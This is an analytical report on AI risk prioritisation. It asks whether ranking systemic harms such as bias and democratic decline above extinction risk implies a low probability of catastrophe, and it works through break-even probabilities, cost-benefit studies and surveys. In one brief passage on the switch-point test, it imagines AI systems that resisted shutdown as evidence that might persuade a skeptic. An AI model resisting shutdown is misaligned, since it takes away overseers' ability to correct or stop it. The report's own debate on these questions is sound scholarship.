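# Does ranking systemic AI harms above extinction risk commit one to a low probability of catastrophe?

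## The ranking of AI risks and the objection to it

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about which to address first. Some worry most about extinction risk, the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans, either because a system acts against its makers' intent (misalignment) or because somebody uses a system to kill (misuse). Others put systemic harms first, meaning large social harms short of catastrophe, such as job loss, entrenched bias, surveillance, concentrated power and democratic decline. The dispute reached a wide public in 2023. That March, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their giant experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the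 risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made a widely read case for emphasizing systemic harms over catastrophic ones in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their normal-technology view is that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people and institutions can govern it in much the same way. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and allow that any of these could turn out catastrophic or even existential. They then list the systemic harms and write that, if AI is normal technology, these "become far more important than the catastrophic ones discussed above."

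### What the ranking asserts

Narayanan and Kapoor support that sentence by arguing that systemic harms arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies existing instabilities in society. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and inequality. They do not compare the size of these harms with that of an extinction, or say how likely an extinction is. *AI as Normal Technology* describes what they take to be the median outcome, and they say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities.

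Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a billion would both forecast that humanity survives in the median outcome. So a reader cannot infer from the forecast how likely its authors think extinction is. The ranking seems to be better evidence of their view, which is why critics have focused on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic harms such as inequality and democratic decline above extinction risk, even though they think these harms, while extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential. They are therefore knowingly ranking a lesser harm above a greater one. They compare their shift of focus to the distinction Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between "decisive" risk, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, and "accumulative" risk, in which smaller AI-induced threats slowly wear down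 economic and political structures. If systemic harms could themselves wipe out humanity, putting them first would be another way of worrying about extinction, and the ranking would be easy to defend.

The "if" at the front of the sentence also matters. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Both sides agreed that "strong AGI", systems that do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper, would not be a normal technology if developed and deployed within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this, but they accept that if it happened, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely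 wrong than slightly wrong.

Inside the condition, then, the ranking is fairly easy to grant. A policymaker, though, has to act without knowing whether the condition holds. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI is normal technology and that extinction is out of the question if it is. Suppose she also gives extinction a one-in-ten chance in the remaining 10% of cases. Her overall probability of extinction is then 1%, and any ranking she uses to make decisions has to survive that figure, which is a good deal less comfortable than the zero she started from. (These numbers are only an illustration; neither camp proposed them.)

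Narayanan had defended a similar ordering two years earlier. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the one-sentence statement by claiming that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent." This thesis is milder than the 2025 one because it grants extinction equal importance and bases the ordering on timing. They argued that present systems already do harm, that people can reduce that harm now, and that runaway AI probably requires a scientific advance whose timing nobody can predict. They concluded that present harms "should be our priority."

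Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023). They held that extinction by a rogue superintelligence should not be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, although some research on it is worthwhile. They were also more open about their reasons, calling such an extinction "an extremely unlikely scenario" without giving a number.

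Narayanan and Kapoor have left the ranking roughly unchanged in their later writing. In May 2026 the writer Derek Thompson published *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, he accepted their argument about slow effects on the labor market but rejected their confidence about safety. They replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agreeing that AI poses misuse risks, warning that AI-assisted cyberattacks put schools, hospitals and power grids in real danger, and arguing about how governments should respond. The reply neither repeats nor withdraws the ranking. *At a glance*, their 2026 index of their own work, still lists the 2025 essay as foundational and describes it as the basis of their next book.

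### The objection

The objection uses three terms. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.01 in an event thinks it has a one in a hundred chance of happening. The *stakes* are how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of its probability. *Expected value* combines the two by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In Kasirzadeh's example, if a language model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

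The same calculation can be applied to extinction. If there is a 1% chance that all of the about 8 billion people alive will die, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. This is an average weighted by probability, not a prediction, since in this simple case either everyone dies or no one does. It allows extinction risk to be compared with other harms. By this measure, a systemic harm that is certain to happen would have to be as bad as 80 million deaths to equal a 1% risk of extinction.

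Critics of the ranking conclude that it makes sense only for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. They reason that effort on systemic harms has a higher expected value than effort on extinction only when the probability of extinction is below some small number, the break-even probability. They infer that anyone who ranks systemic harms first must put the probability of extinction below that number, a claim this report calls the implied cap, and should state the number and defend it.

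The ranking depends heavily on the probability assigned to extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reported. At 10%, the expected toll in a population of 8 billion is 800 million deaths. At one in a million it falls to 8,000, and many social harms could outrank it. All these calculations count only people now alive. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, some people think extinction is vastly worse because it also rules out every life that might have followed. For them, the break-even probability would be far lower still.

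*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the objection to Narayanan and Kapoor by name. It suggests that a low risk is what they "really seem to mean", and replies that a low risk can still deserve priority because what counts is probability multiplied by impact. Anyone who accepts expected value as a guide has to accept that reply. But the post also claims that the impact here is so astronomical that it dwarfs the probability, which does not follow from expected value alone. With a credence of one in ten billion, the expected deaths among people now alive come to less than one. Whether the stakes outweigh the low probability depends on how low it is and on how many future lives one counts.

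Richards and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is eternal damnation. They note that if an outcome is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, which is no way to set priorities. That is a fair answer to anyone who does treat extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't answer the version of the objection that counts 8 billion deaths. Because 8 billion is finite, other harms could outweigh extinction if its probability were small enough, and "extremely unlikely" is too vague to show whether it is.

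Both sides infer what people believe from what they prioritize. Lazar and colleagues asked whether the signatories of the 2023 statement really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. If so, they wrote, the industry leaders among the signatories should shut down their data centers at once. Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers would not want all AI research stopped, and inferred that at some level these researchers regard extinction as a distant likelihood. Critics of the ranking make the same kind of inference about those who defend it. If this inference is unreliable, because people may have other reasons for what they do, then neither side can rely on it.

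### Three meanings of "priority"

Much of the dispute fails to distinguish between priorities for attention, money and law. A person can put systemic harms first in one of these but not in the others, and the strength of the objection differs for each.

In the loosest sense, ranking one risk above another means thinking it deserves more public attention. The *Los Angeles Times* column complains that extinction warnings distract from present harms such as job losses and the environmental damage of data centers. Richards and colleagues make the point more generally, arguing that human attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. It is hard to infer from such a complaint how likely someone thinks extinction is. Worry reduces a risk only when it leads somebody to act, so a person could think extinction fairly likely and still think that more alarmed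 television coverage would add nothing. The columnist does say outright that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind, but the complaint about distraction doesn't depend on that claim.

The objection is strongest when applied to research funding, because a grant spent on one problem is not available for another. A funder can at least ask how much of each risk an additional unit of money would remove. If a foundation with a fixed budget gives all of it to work on systemic harms, it is fair to ask about the expected value of that choice, and the foundation should have an answer. Richards and colleagues partly accept this framework. They say funding has to go to the problems that society identifies as priorities, and they defend low spending on asteroid deflection on the ground that a strike is improbable. Narayanan and Kapoor are surprisingly mild on this point. In *AI as Normal Technology*,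 they say compromise on research funding is healthy. They want more money for neglected questions, such as how malicious actors actually use AI, but do not ask anyone to take it from work on extinction. Asking for a larger budget for one field does not imply any view about the probability of the risk another field studies.

They are much firmer on restrictions. They reject *nonproliferation*, their word for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses to build it, export controls, or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. They also argue that these policies would concentrate the market in a few firms and that a single leak could undo them. The 2026 essay adds that adversaries can match the best models within months.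 It also sets a higher bar for measures that act before any harm has appeared, that burden companies for what other people do with their tools, or that bypass ordinary lawmaking.

None of this requires a low credence in extinction. Someone who put the chance at 20% could oppose a licensing regime if she thought it would fail, and would have more reason to if she thought it would make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe such regimes do in the long run. But they also concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence even as it worsens the risks of normal technology, and that spreading AI widely, which they favor, risks letting a superintelligence escape control. When a policy helps in one scenario and hurts in another, the likelihood of each scenario matters. A legislator who favors openness given this tradeoff has made some judgment about the odds, whether or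 not she puts a number on them.

### What the objection demands, and the possible answers

The objection concerns consistency and does not show that extinction is likely or even possible. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion, counts only present lives and puts systemic harms first may be consistent. Someone who thinks it is one in ten and ranks the same way needs to explain why, and could restore consistency by changing the ranking or, if the evidence allows, lowering the credence. Likewise, a person who puts extinction first on grounds of expected value has to hold and defend a credence above the break-even probability. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thinks that forecasts of AI-driven extinction are better understood as prophecies, because each rests on critical assumptions that nobody can test. If he is right, people who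 put extinction first will also have trouble defending their credence, and pointing out that skeptics have not given a number does not help them.

The skeptic has five possible answers. She can accept the cap and give reasons for thinking that extinction is that improbable. She can bound the priority by limiting either the weight any single outcome may carry or the share of resources any single risk may claim. She can adopt a lexical rule, under which society deals with established harms before speculative ones (roughly, those whose true probability may be zero) and no amount of the latter outweighs the former. She can say that the evidence supports only a range of probabilities for extinction, perhaps one that includes the break-even probability, so she has no single credence for a critic to infer. Or she can refuse to compare expected values at all, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they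 write that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* also took this approach during the alarm of September 2026, arguing that the real counter-argument lay in the framing of the debate and not in the numbers.

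## How a break-even probability is derived from a ranking

The critic's strongest argument does not require an estimate of how likely extinction is. He lets the skeptic decide how bad systemic harms are, how certain they are, and how much an extra dollar does about them. He also agrees to count only people now alive, and asks only that she compare the two kinds of effort by expected value. If she still puts systemic harms first, and her own figures put the break-even probability at 0.1%, she needs some reason to think the true chance of extinction is lower than that. It doesn't help her to say that nobody knows the chance, because if she has no idea whether it is 0.01% or 5%, she also has no idea which effort is worth more.

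### The formula

Imagine a funder with one more billion dollars and two places to spend it. If the money goes to work on extinction risk, its expected value is

r × p × V

where p is the probability of extinction, V is the stakes, and r is the marginal effect, meaning the share of the risk that the extra billion would remove. If the money goes to work on systemic harms, its expected value is

s × q × S

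where S is how bad those harms would be, q is how likely they are, and s is the share of them that the billion would remove. A funder who ranks systemic harms first on grounds of expected value must think that s × q × S is at least as large as r × p × V. Dividing both sides by r × V leaves p on its own:

p ≤ (s / r) × (q × S / V)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is the product of two ratios. The first is how much more effective the money is against systemic harms than against extinction risk, and the second is the size of the expected systemic harm relative to the loss of everyone.

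Suppose the systemic harms are certain (q = 1) and as bad as 8 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8 billion people. Eight million is a thousandth of 8 billion, so if the money would reduce either problem by the same fraction, the break-even probability is 0.1%. For example, suppose the billion dollars would remove a thousandth of whichever problem it goes to. Spending it on systemic harms would prevent the equivalent of 8,000 deaths. For someone whose credence in extinction is 0.1%, spending it on extinction risk would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, which also prevents 8,000 expected deaths. If her credence were 1%, the same spending on extinction risk would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, and she could not put systemic harms first without changing some other figure.

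The marginal effect is the figure she is most likely to change. Biased hiring software and police surveillance already exist, and people know a fair amount about how to limit them, whereas nobody has seen an attempt to prevent extinction by AI succeed or fail. If she thinks money does ten times as much against systemic harms, the break-even probability rises to 1%. At a thousand times as much, it reaches 100%, and her ranking is compatible with any probability of extinction.

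Eight million deaths is only an illustrative figure, and deaths are an awkward unit for lost jobs or a weakened democracy. One way to convert such harms is to estimate what fraction of the value of everyone's remaining life they would take away. A harm that made life 1% worse for all 8 billion people, permanently, would count the same as 80 million deaths. At equal marginal effect, the break-even probability equals the fraction lost, so here it would be 1%. Someone who expects AI to take away a tenth of that value from everyone could therefore put systemic harms first with a credence in extinction of 9%. Critics who assume that the break-even probability must be tiny are assuming that systemic harms are tiny compared with the loss of every life. That may well be right, but it needs its own defense.

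Counting future people makes the break-even probability much lower. If extinction would also prevent 10^16 future lives (ten million billion), and the systemic harms are still as bad as 8 million deaths, the break-even probability is about 8 in 10 billion. Nobody could show that the risk is lower than that. But this figure counts future generations only on the extinction side, so it assumes that systemic harms more or less end with the people now alive. If a surveillance state or a collapse of democracy lasted, and made all those future lives 1% worse, the break-even probability would rise to about 1%.

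| Systemic harms (certain to happen) | Lives lost in extinction | Effect of money on systemic harms, relative to extinction risk | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as 8 million deaths | 8 billion | Equal | 0.1% |
| As bad as 8 million deaths | 8 billion | Ten times as large | 1% |
| Everyone's life 1% worse | 8 billion | Equal | 1% |
| Everyone's life 1% worse | 8 billion | Ten times as large | 10% |
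| As bad as 8 million deaths | 10^16, counting future lives | Equal | 8 in 10 billion |

The probability p needs a time period. A steady risk that adds up to 10% over a century is only about 1% in any one decade, so two people who agree about the danger can quote figures that differ tenfold. It also needs a baseline for how much preventive effort to assume. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the low resulting risk that nobody needs to bother. The baseline is harder to fix for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable just to sell them.

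For a funder deciding how to spend one more dollar, the sensible p is the risk that would remain after everything other people will do anyway. A skeptic may therefore assign a low p because she expects engineers to solve the problem as part of their normal work. Her ranking would be consistent, but she would have to defend that expectation.

The formula also assumes that a dollar spent on one problem does nothing for the other, and that the skeptic and the critic agree on how bad extinction would be. Either assumption might be false, in which case the skeptic could explain her ranking without assuming a low probability of extinction.

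### Thresholds that critics have proposed

Some people who worry about extinction have named a probability they think is high enough to act on. Neel Nanda did so in *Post 45* (2022), which he addressed to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Nanda, who was working on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic, argued that newcomers did not need to hear about future generations or moral philosophy, because most of the movement's practical conclusions follow from either of two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1% chance.

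Nanda's argument is useful to the critics because it doesn't rely on huge numbers of future lives. He gives somewhat more weight to people alive now than to those in the near future, and much more than to those in the distant future. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty, but he used the lower figure because he thought it was enough. He also thought his argument was easier to accept because it didn't require a full commitment to maximizing expected value. He noted that people who have never heard of expected value still want bridges and planes to have failure rates far below 0.1%.

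He did not derive the 1%, though, and it is a threshold for something weaker than a ranking. One of his caveats is that someone could reasonably accept his claims about AI and disease and still consider another problem even bigger, such as climate change, global poverty or factory farming. He disagrees with that position but calls it justifiable. If that caveat is right, a person's priorities alone don't show that she puts the risk below 1%. She may think the problem she prioritizes is very bad, or that she can do more about it.

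Critics also use the arithmetic against people who put the probability at 1% and treat that as a reason for calm. Anyone who means 1%, they argue, accepts 80 million expected deaths and should support doing more. This argument seems right but incomplete, because expected deaths measure the size of the problem, while the formula uses the number of expected deaths that another unit of effort would prevent. If research meant to make AI safer also sped up the building of dangerous systems, r could be close to zero or negative, and a larger p would not make that research a better use of effort.

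### The same method in regulation and economics

US government agencies use break-even analysis for rules whose benefits depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well, such as rules on security against terrorism. The analyst takes the cost of a security measure and the damage an attack would do, and calculates how likely an attack would have to be for the measure to pay for itself.

In an invented example, a measure costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, gives the Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of saving one life as $11.8 million for 2021. Preventing the attack would then be worth $11.8 billion, and halving its chance is worth $100 million if that chance is at least about 1.7% a year. An official who rejects the measure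 because it costs too much has to think the attack is less likely than that, even if she has never estimated its probability. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking reason in the same way. Their difficulty is that nobody has a figure comparable to the measure's $100 million for what society gives up by neglecting systemic harms.

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley use these to put the combined risk at 17% or more per century, or about 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. They expect their package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and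 to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only American lives. In a world of fewer than 9 billion people, a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion gives each American at least a five in nine chance of dying. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves 181,500 American lives on average, out of a population of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start of the decade and gets all the benefits at the end. Discounting the benefits by 7% a year reduces them to $646 billion, which is well above the cost. With inputs they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over twenty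 times the cost.

These figures also give a break-even probability, which is the lowest risk at which the package would pay for itself. If the package always removed the same share of the risk, the break-even probability for all three sources combined over the decade would be about 1.1% on the strict inputs and about 0.09% on the more generous ones. The threshold therefore differs by a factor of twelve between the two sets of inputs, even for someone whose estimate of the risk stays the same.

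The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but concede that a full defense would take more detail than they have room for. The argument supports the package as a whole better than it supports the AI work. AI safety and governance receive up to $10 billion of about $320 billion in itemized costs, so the package could pass the test even if the AI portion achieved nothing. Shulman and Thornley also say that their AI estimates are the most speculative. Outbreaks as bad as COVID-19 have happened often enough to justify the pandemic spending without any forecast of an unprecedented event, but there is no similar record to justify spending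 on AI extinction risk.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, he reckons spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of his scenarios, with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

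The break-even probability depends heavily on how effective the spending is. Spending 1% of GDP a year for twenty years comes to a little under $20,000 per person, ignoring growth and discounting. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying to remove 0.2 percentage points of risk. A program that eliminated the danger entirely would be worth its cost at a probability of 0.2%, but one that removed only a tenth of it would need a probability of 2%. People who disagree only about whether safety research works will therefore get very different break-even probabilities.

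Economists have also asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for the benefits of AI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that brings very fast growth along with a one-time chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should accept a risk as high as 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain more from extra years of life than from extra goods. But if AI would also halve mortality by curing cancer and heart disease, even quite cautious people should accept 25%. The last result depends on treating extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, since each person in the model cares only about her total chance of dying.

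*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) derives a similar threshold. A planner acting on behalf of humanity can either forgo transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people) or build it and accept a probability p of extinction. Let W₀ be total well-being without the technology and W₁ total well-being if AI takes over the economy and everything goes well. If extinction counts as zero, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁. In the paper's baseline, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts future well-being at 3% a year, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. The planner then accepts a risk of at most 0.28%.

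In Growiec and Prettner's model, raising the risk-aversion coefficient from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk from about 45% to about 0.001%. It falls this far because the utility function has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1, so even unlimited wealth can add only a limited amount of well-being, which leaves little to weigh against the loss of everyone's life. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 realistic because most studies of individual behavior find them. They also warn that economists have barely explored whether a measure of how individuals spread their consumption over time can describe humanity's attitude to its own extinction.

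Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop the development of AI. They find that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, even with the coefficient set at 1. But they assume an economy that grows by 30% a year, so people who made this sacrifice would return to their starting level of consumption after about seven years. The result does not mean that people with today's incomes and ordinary growth ahead should give up anything like that much.

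They add that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption even on the low estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing extinction fears. They model his view as a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance of later extinction, about 2% in total, but both figures apply only once AI has taken over. Elsewhere in the paper, they list his overall estimate as below 0.01%. Skeptics like LeCun consider extinction unlikely mainly because they think AI will never take over, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to them.

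These economic studies find that reducing a risk of around 1% can be worth a great deal of money even if future generations count for nothing, so the critics' objection does not depend on unusual views about future people. But none of the studies compares work on extinction with work on systemic harms. A program that returns twenty dollars per dollar spent is worth funding, but it would still rank below one that returns thirty. Ranking the two kinds of work would require the same calculation for surveillance, concentrated power and democratic decline.

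### The switch point

A critic who cannot fill in the formula can more simply ask the skeptic whether she would still put systemic harms first if she believed AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone. If she says no, he can ask about 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, until her answer changes. The probability at which she would reverse the ranking is her break-even probability. If it is 1% and she still ranks systemic harms first, she must think the chance of extinction is below 1%.

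This version is stronger because it does not require her to accept expected value. She may refuse to measure democracy in deaths, care more about injustice than about accidents, or give extra weight to harms that fall on people who did nothing to cause them. The critic doesn't need to know this, because her answer already reflects these views. If a high enough probability would change her mind, she has a switch point. She lacks one only if she would keep the ranking at every probability, and few people would want to say that an even chance of everyone dying should leave society's priorities unchanged.

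But the test may reveal very little. If the skeptic says no at 50%, that shows only that her credence is below 50%, which is also true of many people who are badly frightened of AI. Someone with a switch point of 20% and a credence of 10% would also say no at 50%, even though her credence implies 800 million expected deaths. The critic's conclusion follows only if the switch point is low, and he can't infer that from the skeptic's willingness to reverse her ranking at 50%.

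Answering the question also means imagining more than a different probability. A person who now sees no good evidence for extinction would have to imagine that something had persuaded her, perhaps a series of AI systems that resisted shutdown, or an accepted theory of how control fails. In such a world people would probably know more about how to prevent the disaster, so money spent on prevention would do more good, and she might reverse her ranking partly for that reason. To learn how much the probability itself matters to her, the critic would have to ask her to hold the effectiveness of prevention fixed, and it is not obvious that anyone can reliably imagine this. The inference from switch point to credence also works only for someone who has a credence to compare with the switch point, and some skeptics deny that they have one.

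Narayanan and Kapoor come close to answering the question. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would "obviously" be high enough to make extinction risk a top priority for society. They therefore concede that the probability matters, and that a figure several prominent researchers give would demand a major response if it were sound.

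Their statement that a 10% extinction risk would be "a top priority" does not quite give the probability at which they would rank it above systemic harms. A society can have several top priorities, and democratic decline could be another. Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*, which said the following year that systemic harms would be "far more important". If they would still say this when the chance of extinction was 10%, they need a reason other than its probability. If they would not, they must think the chance is lower than 10% or deny that they have a figure for it.

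Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about a 1% risk goes further. Even for catastrophes that fall short of extinction, they write, billions of lives are at stake, and the expected harm from a 1% risk is so great that "the policy implications are drastic". A government that trusted this estimate and maximized expected utility should increase spending by orders of magnitude and consider measures as severe as stopping AI development. This is the critic's argument, but it comes in a passage warning of the dangers of maximizing expected utility. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because so much would follow from the number, it would be extremely unwise to act on one that has no method behind it. They accept the arithmetic, but not that a policymaker should start from 1%, or that she should decide by expected utility if she did.

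Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar conditional statement about capabilities. They say they would support making the safe transition to artificial general intelligence a global priority if they agreed with the aggregate forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. However, they note that the question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the 96% on that definition, but think it gives policymakers very little information. This suggests that evidence of what AI can do in the world would change their minds, and that a new estimate of the probability of extinction would not be enough by itself.

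Narayanan and Kapoor seem to come closest to giving a probability of their own when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Khan had described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than the figure they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. Dividing 15% by a thousand gives 0.015%, or about one in 6,700, which amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. This probability is well below the break-even probability of 0.1% for systemic harms as bad as 8 million deaths. If 0.015% were their own estimate, their ranking would be consistent on those assumptions.

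The essay says that someone must put the probability of catastrophe below 0.015% to count as a techno-optimist, but it never applies that label to its authors. A person can accept that threshold and still put the probability at 0.5%, or decline to give an estimate. The rest of the essay argues that nobody, including its authors, has a sound basis for such an estimate.

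## Explanations of the ranking other than a low probability

Since Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of extinction, their critics try to infer one from the ranking. This kind of inference often fails in ordinary life. If someone gives more to a flood charity than to an earthquake charity, we can't tell from her donations whether she thinks floods are more likely, that they do more damage, or that sandbags work better than anything she could buy against an earthquake.

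### Inferring beliefs from choices

Philosophers and economists have a formal method for working out what people believe from what they choose. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, described one version in 1926. Suppose someone prefers prize A to prize B and is offered two bets on an event she doesn't otherwise care about. The first pays A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, and the second pays the other way round. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think the event is as likely as not. Ramsey then used even-chance bets to measure how much she values other things. A prize that she finds exactly as good as an even chance of A or B lies halfway between them in value. With this scale of values, he could measure her credence in other events. If A is worth 100 to her and B is worth 0, and she finds a sure prize worth 5 exactly as good as a bet that pays A if it snows tomorrow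 and B otherwise, her credence in snow is 5%.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version in 1954. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if maximizing expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how much she values each outcome. Only one set of probabilities fits her choices, provided each outcome has the same utility whatever the state of the world.

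That proviso is a problem for the critic. Money may be worth more or less to a person when she is ill than when she is well, so a theory of health insurance has to let utility vary with her health. The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni developed theories for such cases. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explained in 1990 that once utility can vary in this way, a person's preferences no longer determine her probabilities. Her choices depend on each state's probability multiplied by the utility of what happens there, so an observer can double the weight he gives to illness, halve every utility in that state, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and predict the same choices. Savage's axioms guarantee that some fixed scale of utility fits her choices, but not that she values things on that scale.

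A person's choices don't reveal how likely she thinks extinction is unless we also know how much she values the outcomes. Nobody would pay for a bet that delivers $1,000 if humanity dies out, however likely she thought it was, because she could never spend the winnings. Critics who infer a probability of extinction from someone's priorities face the same problem. A funder who is indifferent between reducing extinction risk and reducing systemic harms might put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and count it as 8 billion deaths, or put it at 5% and count it as only 160 million. The product is 8 million either way, so she would spend her money identically. Her ranking limits only the product of probability, stakes and marginal effect, relative to the same product for systemic harms.

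One response is that people have credences even when their choices don't determine them. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, argues that theories implying the same preferences can still differ in the psychology they describe if they represent credences very differently. If so, the critic still couldn't infer a skeptic's credence from her ranking, but he could reasonably ask her what it is.

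The critic's better response is that the skeptic can't assign whatever stakes she likes in an argument about ethics. Hardly anyone would say that 8 billion deaths are only as bad as 160 million. If she counts deaths in the ordinary way and agrees that money is equally effective against both problems, her ranking does limit her credence in catastrophe. To keep a higher credence, she has to defend a large enough change to another factor. If her credence is 5% and the break-even probability is 0.1%, the other factors together have to make up a 50-fold difference.

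### What people say when asked for both

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans and Chinese about extinction from any cause. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. When one of the American samples ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Despite this low ranking, most of these participants didn't consider extinction very unlikely, since about three-quarters put the chance at 1% or more. They probably didn't think prevention was hopeless either, since 92.4% of another American sample said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

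Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the Americans gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so their low ranking of extinction was consistent with assigning it a fairly high probability.

However, an experiment with 1,000 Americans casts doubt on this explanation. Half first considered how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. Thinking about this smaller disaster lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and three other issues than the control group did. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value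 didn't change people's priorities either. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't base their priorities mainly on how likely they think extinction is and how likely it would have to be to become the top priority.

This weakens the inference from ranking to credence, at least when the ranking comes from the general public, but it doesn't show that the ranking is justified. A threshold of 30% means tolerating up to 2.4 billion expected deaths before extinction comes first, which needs a justification that the survey did not ask for. The answers also depended on the question. When an American sample considered extinction on its own, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Many participants may never have compared their beliefs about extinction with their priorities, but scholars who publish and defend a ranking should have done so.

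### How bad extinction would be

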